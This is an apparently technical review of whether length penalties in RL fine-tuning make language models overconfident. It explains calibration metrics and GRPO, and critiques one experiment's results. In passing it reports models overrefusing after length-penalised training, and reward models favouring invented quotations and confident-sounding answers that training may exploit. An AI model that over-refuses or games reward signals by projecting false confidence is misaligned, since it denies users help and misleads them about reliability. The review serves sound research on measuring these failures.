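# Overconfidence in fine-tuned language models: does training for concision erode calibrated uncertainty?

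## What calibration is, and how models are trained to be brief

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a huge body of text (pre-training), then to follow instructions and give answers people like (post-training). Many now also train it to be brief, since long answers cost more to generate and take longer to read. Training for brevity might also make a model more confident than it should be. A short answer has less room to express doubt, so a missing "I may be wrong" could be only a change of style, or it could accompany a change in the model's confidence in its answers. Lamparth and colleagues, in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), found that a model became overconfident once they penalised length in training. Other researchers have shortened models' output without seeing this harm, so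 the effect depends a good deal on what they shortened, how they did it, and which kind of confidence they measured.

### Calibration, and the four places where confidence shows

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If it makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, then about 80 of them should be correct, to take the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence:

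$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy. Even an accurate model can be overconfident, for example if it is right 90% of the time but always claims to be certain. A less accurate model that is right 55% of the time is calibrated if it reports 55% confidence in every answer.

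The definition leaves open what counts as "confidence", and researchers read it off a language model in four places.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. On a multiple-choice question, the experimenter reads the probability the model assigns to each letter from A to D. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, stress that the model has to see the lettered options first, because otherwise the probability of a single answer is split among its paraphrases ("Washington", "George Washington, the first US president"). For open questions, one method is to ask the model whether a proposed answer is true and read the probability of "True". Another, used by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) in *Just Ask for Calibration*, is to sample ten answers to the same question and count how often the most common one appears.

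Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "90%" or a phrase from a fixed scale like "highly likely". Hedges are expressions of doubt that the model includes without being asked, like "probably" or "I may be wrong". Abstention is when the model declines to answer, writes "I don't know", or points out that the question lacks necessary information.

A model's hedging, answer probabilities, stated confidence and abstention can change independently. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is probably Canberra", and further training removes the "probably". The probability of "Canberra" relative to "Sydney" can stay the same. So can the percentage the model gives when asked how confident it is, because that percentage is text written in reply to a different prompt. Training can also sharpen the probabilities without changing the hedging. Abstention also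 depends on a threshold below which the model stops answering, and training can shift that threshold without changing the model's confidence.

Some evidence supports this separation between a model's probabilities and its wording. Raising a model's temperature flattens its probabilities, so that less likely tokens come up more often, and is a known remedy for overconfident probabilities. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) raised the temperature to the maximum and found that the models still preferred words of certainty to words of doubt.

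### How to measure it

The usual summary number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The experimenter sorts the answers into groups (bins) of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

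Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th bin and $n$ is the total number of answers. For example, a model might give 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the first bin is 70%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. Accuracy in the second bin is 60%, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

ECE uses absolute gaps, so an underconfident model also gets a high ECE, and a rise in ECE does not by itself show overconfidence. Showing that requires comparing average confidence with accuracy (here 78% against 66%). ECE can also rise without any change in confidence. If training leaves the 90% claims in place but the model now gets 36 of those 60 answers right instead of 42, ECE rises to 0.18. The model is more overconfident because its accuracy fell. Brevity can reduce accuracy, so this could happen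 in many of the experiments on it.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $f_i$ in each answer and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and a model that claims 50% every time scores 0.25. The model in the example scores 0.246, which is barely better. If it had claimed 70% for the first 60 answers, as it should have, it would have scored 0.222.

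Neither ECE nor accuracy measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In an extreme case given by Tian and colleagues, a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and reports 50% confidence each time has a perfect ECE. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does measure this separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the example with the 90% claims, AUROC is about 0.55, and it stays there if those claims become 70% claims, because the order of the answers doesn't change. AUROC therefore doesn't measure calibration, while the Brier score combines calibration and separation in one number.

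The distinction matters because relabelling a model's confidence scores after training can correct inflation, but it can't restore the scores' order if training has destroyed it.

ECE values from different papers are also not directly comparable. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each, and Tian and colleagues describe a version that squares the gaps. The method of getting a model's confidence matters even more. For ChatGPT on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Tian and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.140 from sampled answers and 0.068 from the percentages the model stated. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the opposite order with newer models. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's openly available model, the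 ECE was 0.11 from the probability of "True", 0.41 from stated percentages and 0.45 from a scale of verbal labels. Part of the difference between the two papers probably comes from the set-up. Tian and colleagues asked about the model's own best guess, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had the model rate all four options of each question in turn, three of which are wrong. Still, a claim that training damaged calibration needs to name the measure, because the ECE for one model on one set of questions varied by a factor of about four depending on which measure was used.

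### How post-training works

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest kind of fine-tuning. Developers collect example answers and raise the probability that the model gives to each token in them, as in pre-training but with chosen text. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token. The expected loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies, a standard result that Guo and colleagues cite. So in principle the loss penalises overconfidence. A model that gives 95% to something that happens 70% of the time has a higher expected loss than one that gives it 70%.

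Reinforcement learning works from scores instead of examples. The model writes an answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a second network trained on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the scorer is a program that checks the answer, typically giving 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if not, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). RLVR works for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, but much less well for advice or essays.

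Many of the experiments on brevity use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it runs with either kind of scorer. For each question it goes like this:

1. The current model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question.
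2. The reward model or the checking program gives each answer a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group, and the result is the answer's "advantage":

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, with a cap on how far any single update can go.

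With four answers and rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Advantages depend only on differences within the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that if all the rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even if every answer was wrong.

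The training objective also penalizes the model for drifting away from a frozen reference copy. The penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The reference is usually the model as it was before training, though the original DeepSeekMath procedure refreshes the copy at the start of each round. The KL term limits total drift but doesn't specifically restrict changes in confidence, so the model can still become more confident within that limit.

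Plain GRPO pushes models towards short correct answers and long wrong ones, even when brevity is not a training goal. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) attributes this to the way the algorithm spreads an answer's advantage evenly over its tokens, which gives each token more credit in a short correct answer and a smaller penalty in a long wrong one.

### What post-training was found to do to calibration

Earlier work found that post-training tends to harm calibration by itself, so any study of how brevity affects confidence has to account for this. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that their pre-trained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that calibration improved with model size, up to 52 billion parameters. In a brief side experiment, models tested after RLHF looked badly miscalibrated. Using a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three separate tests,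 which suggests that RLHF had made the probabilities more extreme but preserved most of their information.

A year later OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed the same pattern. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, GPT-4 was highly calibrated before post-training and markedly less so afterward. Tian and colleagues then compared versions of Llama 70B and found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of the model's probabilities.

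Suppose the evidence favours answer A over answer B by 70 to 30. A model trained to match frequencies should give A a probability of 0.7, but a model trained to maximise reward does best by always answering A, so its probability for A moves towards 1. Tian and colleagues give roughly this explanation, and Kadavath and colleagues were not surprised by their own result for the same reason.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found similar results more recently when they tested six open models on MMLU before and after post-training. ECE rose for all six. The smallest increase was for Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.06 to 0.11, and the largest was for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, from 0.06 to 0.42. Accuracy also rose for all six, so the overconfidence in these models did not come from getting worse at the task. The kind of post-training seems to matter as well. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*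 (2025) compares three models of one lineage. The pre-trained model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

Comparing a model before and after RLHF with a length penalty is not enough to tell whether the penalty made it overconfident, because RLHF alone might have done so. Isolating the penalty's effect requires a second run with the same training but no penalty.

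### Three pressures towards brevity

"Training for concision" covers at least three practices, which act on different parts of the output.

One way is to shorten the final answer, the part the user reads. This comes up mostly in RLHF, because reward models have a well-documented bias toward longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a test for this bias using school mathematics questions. For each question, the researchers prepared a concise correct answer, a wordy correct answer and an incorrect one, then checked whether the reward model picked the correct answer equally often in both styles. A model trained against a biased reward model learns to pad its answers, so developers penalize length. The same paper cites earlier work in which such corrections often went too far and hurt performance.

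The second practice is to shorten the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. In ordinary RLVR, a correct answer earns the same reward after 50 tokens of reasoning as after 2,000, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) observes, so nothing limits the length. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) compares several remedies: fine-tuning on the shortest correct solution out of eight, cutting the reasoning off at a hard limit, a penalty that sets in gradually near the limit, a penalty relative to the shortest and longest answers in the group, and pairwise comparisons that reward the shorter of two correct answers.

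Training can also reward an answer for fitting a fixed format that a program can read. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) weighted its reward 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for format, before adding any penalty for length. Even a format that allows long answers can leave no place for a caveat or an "I don't know". *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) used a format penalty partly to get shorter responses, and set it at half the penalty for a wrong answer. The small model in that paper ran into its limit of 4,096 tokens on 90% of hard logic puzzles.

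Shortening the final answer puts hedges at risk first. Shortening the chain of thought removes steps in which the model might have caught a mistake, which could affect both accuracy and confidence. So a result about one kind of shortening can't be assumed to hold for another without evidence.

### The length penalty

In its general form a length penalty subtracts a charge from the score:

$$R(x,y)=S(x,y)-\lambda\,\ell(y)$$

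$S$ is the score that a reward model or a checking program gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\ell(y)$ is the length of the answer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the length penalty. The penalty applies whether or not the answer is correct.

A per-token penalty can favor a wrong answer over a correct one when the score is just 1 or 0. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, a correct answer of 1,200 tokens earns −0.2, while a wrong answer of 100 tokens earns −0.1. If a question is so hard that every answer in the group is wrong, the rewards differ only by length, and the model learns to give shorter wrong answers.

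The alternative is to charge only correct answers. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, do it with the reward

$$R(x,y)=\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}]\,\bigl(1-\alpha f(\ell(y))\bigr), \qquad 0\le\alpha<1$$

where $f$ compares the length with that of other correct answers to the same prompt and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.90 and one that is a standard deviation longer earns about 0.85. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length. A long correct answer therefore always beats a wrong one, and a question with no correct answers exerts no pull towards brevity. The method cost little accuracy in their tests: a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used about half the tokens on easy mathematics problems with similar accuracy, and 30% fewer on a harder set with a loss of about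 one percentage point. Those figures say nothing about confidence, of course.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* reports that earlier work had found training more stable when only correct answers were penalized for length, but had not settled why. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that adjusts the penalty according to how often the model gets the question right. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) penalizes only correct answers for relative length, and penalizes them more on questions the model mostly gets right, but gives −1 to any answer that exceeds the maximum length. This brings back some pressure to shorten failed attempts, since exceeding the maximum is now worse than being wrong.

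Penalizing length only in correct answers requires a way to check whether an answer is correct. A reward model scores how good an answer looks, with no cutoff between right and wrong, so in RLHF the length penalty normally applies to every answer.

Because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards in the group, a small length penalty can produce large advantages. For example, if four correct answers have rewards of 1.00, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94 after a slight length penalty, their advantages are about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, as large as those between right and wrong answers in the earlier example. Halving the penalty would halve the spread and leave the advantages the same. Arora and Zanette avoid this by subtracting the average reward of the other answers without dividing by the spread. When a reward model scores the answers, they rarely tie, so the size of the penalty still matters, and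 a higher $\lambda$ gives length more weight relative to everything else that affects the reward model's score.

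## The main experiment: a length penalty that made a model overconfident

The experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* uses a reward model to score answers and applies a length penalty to every one. Lamparth, Fein, Haupt, Hussing and Kochenderfer trained a small chat model twelve times, changing only the strength of the penalty and the random seed. They then asked each version trivia questions and how sure it was of its answers. Compared with the unpenalised versions, the most heavily penalised ones wrote answers about a sixth shorter, stated slightly more confidence and got many more trivia questions wrong.

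### The set-up

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available reward model, scored the responses, and its weights stayed frozen throughout. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of general requests.

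The training algorithm was GRPO, with groups of four answers of at most 256 tokens each and a KL weight β of 0.02. Each run lasted 600 updates. With four answers per batch on a single GPU, each update probably used one prompt, so a whole run used about 600 prompts, which is not much training.

Lamparth and colleagues used TRL, a training library from Hugging Face. According to the *TRL documentation*, its version of GRPO by default omits the original DeepSeekMath formula's division by each answer's length, because that division biases training on length. Lamparth and colleagues describe their configuration as standard. If they kept this default, the algorithm itself put little pressure on length, and the runs without a penalty make a cleaner comparison.

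### What a caveat costs

The reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ was

$$\tilde R(x,y)=R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n_{\mathrm{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

where $R_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $n_{\mathrm{tok}}$ the number of tokens in the answer. Lamparth and colleagues set λ to 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds at each value.

Suppose an answer ends with 60 tokens of caveats saying that the figures may be out of date, that sources disagree and that the reader should check. The length penalty for these caveats is 4 × 60/100 = 2.4 points at λ = 4, and 4.8 points at λ = 8. Training will favour keeping them only if they raise the reward model's score by more than the penalty. That is hard to achieve when strong reward models tend to score confident answers higher, as *One Bias After Another* found.

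The penalty can also turn the order of a group of answers upside down. In this invented example, the reward model likes longer answers a little more:

| Answer | Tokens | Reward model's score | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 4 | Advantage at λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 220 | 12 | +1.3 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| B | 180 | 11 | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| C | 160 | 10 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| D | 120 | 9 | −1.3 | +1.4 | +1.4 |

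Without a penalty, training makes answer A more likely and D less likely. With either penalty, it does the opposite, even though the reward model still gives A the highest score. How often this happens in practice depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are. If scores within a group differ by 10 points, a 100-token difference in length at λ = 4 won't reverse their order.

RLHF usually makes answers longer, but the 256-token limit left little room for that in this experiment. The unpenalised runs averaged 204 tokens in the final test, compared with 192 for the starting model. The comparison is therefore between a penalised model and an unpenalised one that could hardly pad its answers.

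### How the authors measured confidence

After training, Lamparth and colleagues asked each version of the model 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Their prompt, taken from Tian and colleagues, instructs the model to reply with only its single best guess and the probability that the guess is right, so replies should be short at every value of λ. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then judged whether each guess meant the same as the reference answer.

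These pairs of stated probability and judged correctness gave the average confidence, accuracy, AUROC and ECE (with ten equal-width bins). Each version also answered 1,000 MMLU questions as a check on general ability, replying with a letter that a program read. A separate measurement of length used 50 UltraFeedback prompts held out of training, with four answers to each.

The experiment measured only stated confidence, one of the four places where confidence shows. It did not measure the model's token probabilities, count hedges in its ordinary answers or record how often it declined to answer.

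### The results

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. Lamparth and colleagues computed them by resampling both the seeds and the test samples, so the intervals reflect variation between training runs and in which questions were sampled.

| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 [194, 212] | 188 [181, 195] | 170 [161, 179] |
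| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 [0.78, 0.82] | 0.82 [0.80, 0.83] | 0.84 [0.82, 0.85] |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 [0.53, 0.58] | 0.52 [0.47, 0.57] | 0.41 [0.29, 0.52] |
| ECE | 0.26 | 0.25 [0.23, 0.28] | 0.30 [0.26, 0.34] | 0.41 [0.32, 0.50] |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 [0.71, 0.74] | 0.71 [0.67, 0.74] | 0.65 [0.62, 0.69] |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 [0.59, 0.62] | 0.61 [0.59, 0.63] | 0.62 [0.60, 0.63] |

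At λ = 8, the changes in stated confidence, TriviaQA accuracy, ECE and AUROC are all statistically significant. At λ = 4, the changes are in the same direction but at or near the threshold of significance. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to having only four seeds. That may be right, but the λ = 4 results are also compatible with a very small effect, or none. Answers in those runs averaged 188 tokens, about the same as the starting model's, so the weaker penalty did little more than cancel the lengthening caused by RLHF.

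The model was already overconfident before the experiment. Its stated confidence averaged 81%, but it was right 56% of the time. The stronger length penalty made the overconfidence much worse.

The λ = 0 runs, which serve as the control, had the same 600 updates and the same reward model, and their confidence, accuracy and ECE ended almost exactly where they started. Lamparth and colleagues therefore attribute the shift to the penalty rather than to RLHF itself. That seems well supported for this round of training, but it doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause of overconfidence more generally, since Meta's own post-training is part of the starting point and may be responsible for much of the original gap. A longer unpenalised run might also have changed confidence. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their run was much shorter than those in earlier work that linked RLHF to a more assertive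 tone.

The interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions, sampling error would account for only about three points either way. Most of the width must come from differences between the four runs, which I roughly estimate have a standard deviation of 12 points. Some runs may have lost only a few points of accuracy and others more than 20. The average of 0.41 may therefore not describe a typical run, and it would help to know whether the penalty does moderate damage every time or severe damage some of the time.

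### How much is confidence and how much is accuracy

Roughly four-fifths of the increase in overconfidence came from the model getting more questions wrong. The gap between average confidence and accuracy was 0.80 − 0.56 = 0.24 at λ = 0 and 0.84 − 0.41 = 0.43 at λ = 8. Of the extra 0.19, lower accuracy contributed 0.15 and higher confidence 0.04. If accuracy had stayed at 0.56, the gap would have grown only to 0.28.

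The split at λ = 4 is similar, with 0.02 from confidence and 0.04 from accuracy, but these figures are so small that rounding could change the proportions.

The calibration failure is still real. If the model's stated confidence had tracked its accuracy, it would have fallen by about 15 points, but it rose by 4. The model became overconfident mostly because it gave fewer correct answers, so "training for brevity made the model surer of itself" describes the result poorly.

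The fall in AUROC from 0.72 to 0.65 looks like a further kind of damage. Lost answers can produce nearly all of that fall by themselves, however. Take 100 questions, of which the model at λ = 0 gets 56 right. Suppose 15 of those 56, picked at random, turn wrong, while the stated confidence on every question stays the same. The 15 new errors then carry the same confidence as the remaining right answers, so a comparison between those two groups gives 0.5, a coin toss. The 44 old errors still give 0.72. Averaged over all 59 errors, AUROC comes to

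$$\frac{44\times 0.72+15\times 0.5}{59}\approx 0.66$$

against a measured 0.65. The calculation is crude, since it treats four rather different runs as one. Still, it suggests that the penalty did not scramble the model's stated confidence. The numbers look much like those of a model that lost about a quarter of its correct answers and went on reporting its old confidence in them.

Lamparth and colleagues contrast their result with the damage that Kadavath and colleagues repaired by adjusting a single temperature. Rescaling the stated percentages could lower ECE here too, but it would not change accuracy or AUROC. Most of the repair would have to come from recovering the correct answers the model lost.

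The authors also tested for sycophancy by asking the model questions, objecting to its answers and counting how often it changed them. It did so 67% of the time at λ = 0, 71% at λ = 4 and 70% at λ = 8, with no significant trend. The questions came from a different set, so the comparison with TriviaQA is loose. But a model that had become more certain of its answers should change them less often, and the penalised versions did not. The penalty may have raised the model's stated confidence without making it more certain of its answers.

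### Why multiple-choice accuracy held

MMLU accuracy stayed between 0.61 and 0.62 across the trained versions while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. A general loss of knowledge would have lowered both. If the model guesses among the four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, an MMLU accuracy of 0.61 corresponds to knowing 48% of the answers. Had it lost the same fraction of that knowledge as of its correct TriviaQA answers, 15 in 56, it would know about 35% and score around 0.51. It scored 0.62, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.63.

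Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the loss is specific to free-form accuracy, but this doesn't explain why it occurs there. One possible explanation is the difference between recognising an answer and producing one. MMLU includes the right answer in the prompt, so the model only has to pick its letter from four options, whereas TriviaQA requires it to produce a name or a date unaided. Training that disturbs how the model starts and words its answers could damage its ability to produce them without affecting its ability to recognise them.

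A more obvious explanation, that brief answers leave no room to work things out, fits badly here. The TriviaQA prompt calls for a guess and a number at every value of λ, so if the models followed that instruction, the unpenalised versions had no more room than the penalised ones.

The grading could also explain part of the difference. A program reads the letter on MMLU, while on TriviaQA another language model decides whether the guess is close enough. A heavily penalised model might write clipped guesses, such as a surname where the reference answer has a full name, and the judge might reject some of them. The model might also garble the requested format. In either case, measured accuracy would fall by more than knowledge did. We can't tell from the averages whether this accounts for one point of the 15 or ten, but reading a few hundred of the rejected guesses would help a lot.

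### The limits of the evidence

Lamparth and colleagues list most of the limits themselves. They used one training dataset, one reward model and one policy (the model under training). The TriviaQA accuracy, ECE and AUROC all depend on the same judge, so an error in its grading would affect all three, and they shouldn't count as independent confirmations. Stated confidence, which rose by 0.04, is the only TriviaQA figure that doesn't depend on the judge.

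They attribute the shift to reward bias substitution, in which the penalty made length less rewarding and training increased confidence instead, as another way to raise the reward model's score. They did not test this directly. They propose comparing several answers to the same prompt, holding length constant, to see whether the reward model scores the more confident ones higher. Based on earlier studies of reward models, they expect that it does.

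That explanation also assumes that a habit of dropping hedges from advice and essays carries over into the number the model gives when someone asks how sure it is. This could well happen, but ordinary UltraFeedback requests rarely ask for a probability, so training can have rewarded confident wording but hardly ever a confident percentage. Counting the hedges in the answers at each λ would at least show whether the model learned to drop them.

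Some independent evidence shows that this reward model has preferences that a length penalty could push training towards. Wang and colleagues (2026), whose audit Lamparth and colleagues cite, rewrote answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with a stronger language model's judgments. Of the 17 features they tested, the reward model favoured 10 that the stronger model marked down. These included triple spaces between words, invented quotations from named officials and made-up supporting details. The audit did not cover expressed confidence, but favouring invented details might also reduce factual accuracy, which could explain the drop on TriviaQA without involving confidence.

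The most awkward gap is abstention. A judge that compares replies with a reference answer will mark "I don't know" as wrong, so a model that declined more often would lose accuracy without making more false claims. The authors think this is unlikely, partly because the judge uses reference answers rather than the reward model's standard of quality. That doesn't help, because a refusal doesn't match a reference answer either. A better argument is that refusals should carry low stated confidence, so more of them would have lowered average confidence and raised AUROC. Instead, average confidence rose and AUROC fell.

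That reply holds only if the refusals included a probability. At λ = 8 the gap between average confidence and accuracy (0.43) is larger than the ECE (0.41), which is impossible if all the figures come from the same answers, because absolute gaps averaged over bins can't be smaller than the overall gap. Rounding doesn't quite explain this. Perhaps some of the model's replies contained no readable probability and counted towards accuracy but not ECE, though a quirk in the binning could have the same effect. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason to look at the replies before concluding that every lost point of accuracy was a confident mistake.

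According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) had already trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with the same form of length penalty and a different reward model. Quality still declined late in training, which Miao and colleagues attributed to excessive caution, as the models refused too often. They showed this with examples but did not measure it against an unpenalised model. Lamparth and colleagues take this as further evidence that a length penalty pushes training towards some other fault. The result also suggests that the fault need not be overconfidence and might even be close to its opposite.

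### What a replication would have to vary

Further tests should vary the reward model first, because the authors' explanation depends on its preference for confident answers. If a penalty equally strong relative to the scores produced the same overconfidence under a reward model without that preference, the result would count against the explanation. The policy matters nearly as much. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any correction to a reward on at least two starting models of different lineages, but their own experiment used only one. That model was small, and the results don't show whether a model many times larger would lose answers in the same way.

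The experiment used a fixed λ that was not fitted to the reward model's actual bias. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) found that a length penalty can overshoot and leave reward models preferring shorter answers, whereas a correction fitted to each model's scores brought the correlation between reward and length to about zero. The λ = 8 runs may have overshot in this way, since their answers ended up shorter than the starting model's. Repeating the experiment with a fitted correction would show whether the harm comes from removing a reward for length or from adding a reward for shortness. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) rescales the reward by a factor instead of subtracting a penalty. This shortened chat answers under a reward model without losing reward, and a further experiment could measure its effect on stated confidence. Testing more values of λ, particularly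 between 4 and 8, would show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly.

A further control would help separate the effect of brevity from the effect of disrupted training. At λ = 8, the length penalty may outweigh the reward model's score in many groups, leaving the model with little training signal about quality for much of its training. Any strong penalty on something irrelevant, such as the number of commas, might lower accuracy just as much. Comparing runs with equal KL divergence from the starting model would address the same concern.

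A replication should record refusals, unreadable replies and token probabilities, count hedges, and grade at least some answers by exact match instead of with a language model. It should also raise the 256-token limit and use more than four seeds, because the λ = 8 runs seem to have differed so much. It would need only modest resources, since the code is public and each experiment that needed a GPU ran on a single one.

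No replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The closest recent result on accuracy comes from *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), which trained a model on scores from a frozen critic and varied how strongly the scores were corrected for length. Responses became 35% shorter with no correction and 34% longer with full correction. Accuracy rose and fell with length, even though longer responses had been less often correct in the data behind the critic. The paper warns against concluding that length caused the change in accuracy, because the correction affected both. The same caution applies to Lamparth and colleagues' result, because the penalty changed what the model was learning to do as well as the length of its responses.

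## Training that makes models overconfident without any pressure for brevity

Confidence barely changed in Lamparth and colleagues' runs without a length penalty, but other researchers have linked reinforcement learning to overconfidence even without one. Their experiments suggest three causes: reward models that score confident answers higher, rewards that depend only on whether an answer is right, and a step in GRPO's calculations. Any of these could also cause overconfidence in a run that penalises length, so we need to know how much each one alone changes confidence, and which kind.

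### Reward models that score confident answers higher

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor answers that state high confidence. They used RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. They added a random confidence score to every answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and explained the scale in the prompt. Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently gave more reward to the one with the high confidence score, whether the answer was a preferred or a rejected one. When the rejected answer had a high confidence score and the preferred answer a low one, the reward models picked the rejected answer far more often than they did without the scores.

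Length can't explain this preference, since the two copies differ only in the number. The test is close to the equal-length comparison that Lamparth and colleagues proposed for their own reward model, but it used other reward models and a number in a fixed format. So we can't tell from it whether a reward model scores "It is Canberra" above "It is probably Canberra".

A biased reward model matters only if the model in training learns the bias. Leng and colleagues first used CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, to compare released models before and after preference training. The models' stated confidence was spread over the scale before this training but was mostly at the top afterward.

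Leng and colleagues' own training runs gave more mixed results. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each answer's reward with that prediction. They started from versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that had only had supervised fine-tuning. They write that plain PPO made calibration worse, but for Llama 3 8B, ECE was lower after PPO in nine of twelve comparisons (six question sets, each with direct answers and with a chain of thought). For Mistral 7B with direct answers, ECE mostly rose, by less than 0.02.

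The bias shows up much more clearly in a variant where a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked the model to state its confidence. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA with direct answers:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Plain PPO | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
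| The same, with a corrected reward model | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| The same, with a corrected reward calculation | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

An AUROC of 0.51 means that stated confidence carried almost no information about which answers were right. We would expect this from a model that has learned to write nearly the same high number every time.

In Leng and colleagues' experiments, the reward model's preference for confidence affected the stated numbers mainly when training rewarded stated numbers. This fits a caution that *Reward Bias Substitution* repeats from the audit of its own reward model, that a model in training need not learn every bias its reward model has. Plain PPO is the closer parallel to Lamparth and colleagues' runs, because their training prompts rarely asked for a probability. Neither plain PPO nor their training at λ = 0 did consistent harm. Leng and colleagues' work therefore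 supports the claim that reward models reward confidence, which is half of the explanation for the length-penalty result. It gives less support to the other half, that training on ordinary requests carries this preference over into a stated percentage.

One of the two corrections in the table retrains the reward model so that high confidence raises the score of a preferred answer and lowers the score of a rejected one. The other scores the answer without its confidence line and compares that score with a running average. High confidence then raises the reward for an above-average answer and lowers it for a below-average one. Both corrections cut ECE by a lot without reducing accuracy on this question set. Neither raised AUROC by more than 0.002 over plain PPO's, so ECE seems to have improved because the models stated lower confidence overall, not because they got better at telling which answers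 were wrong.

### Rewarding agreement and words of certainty

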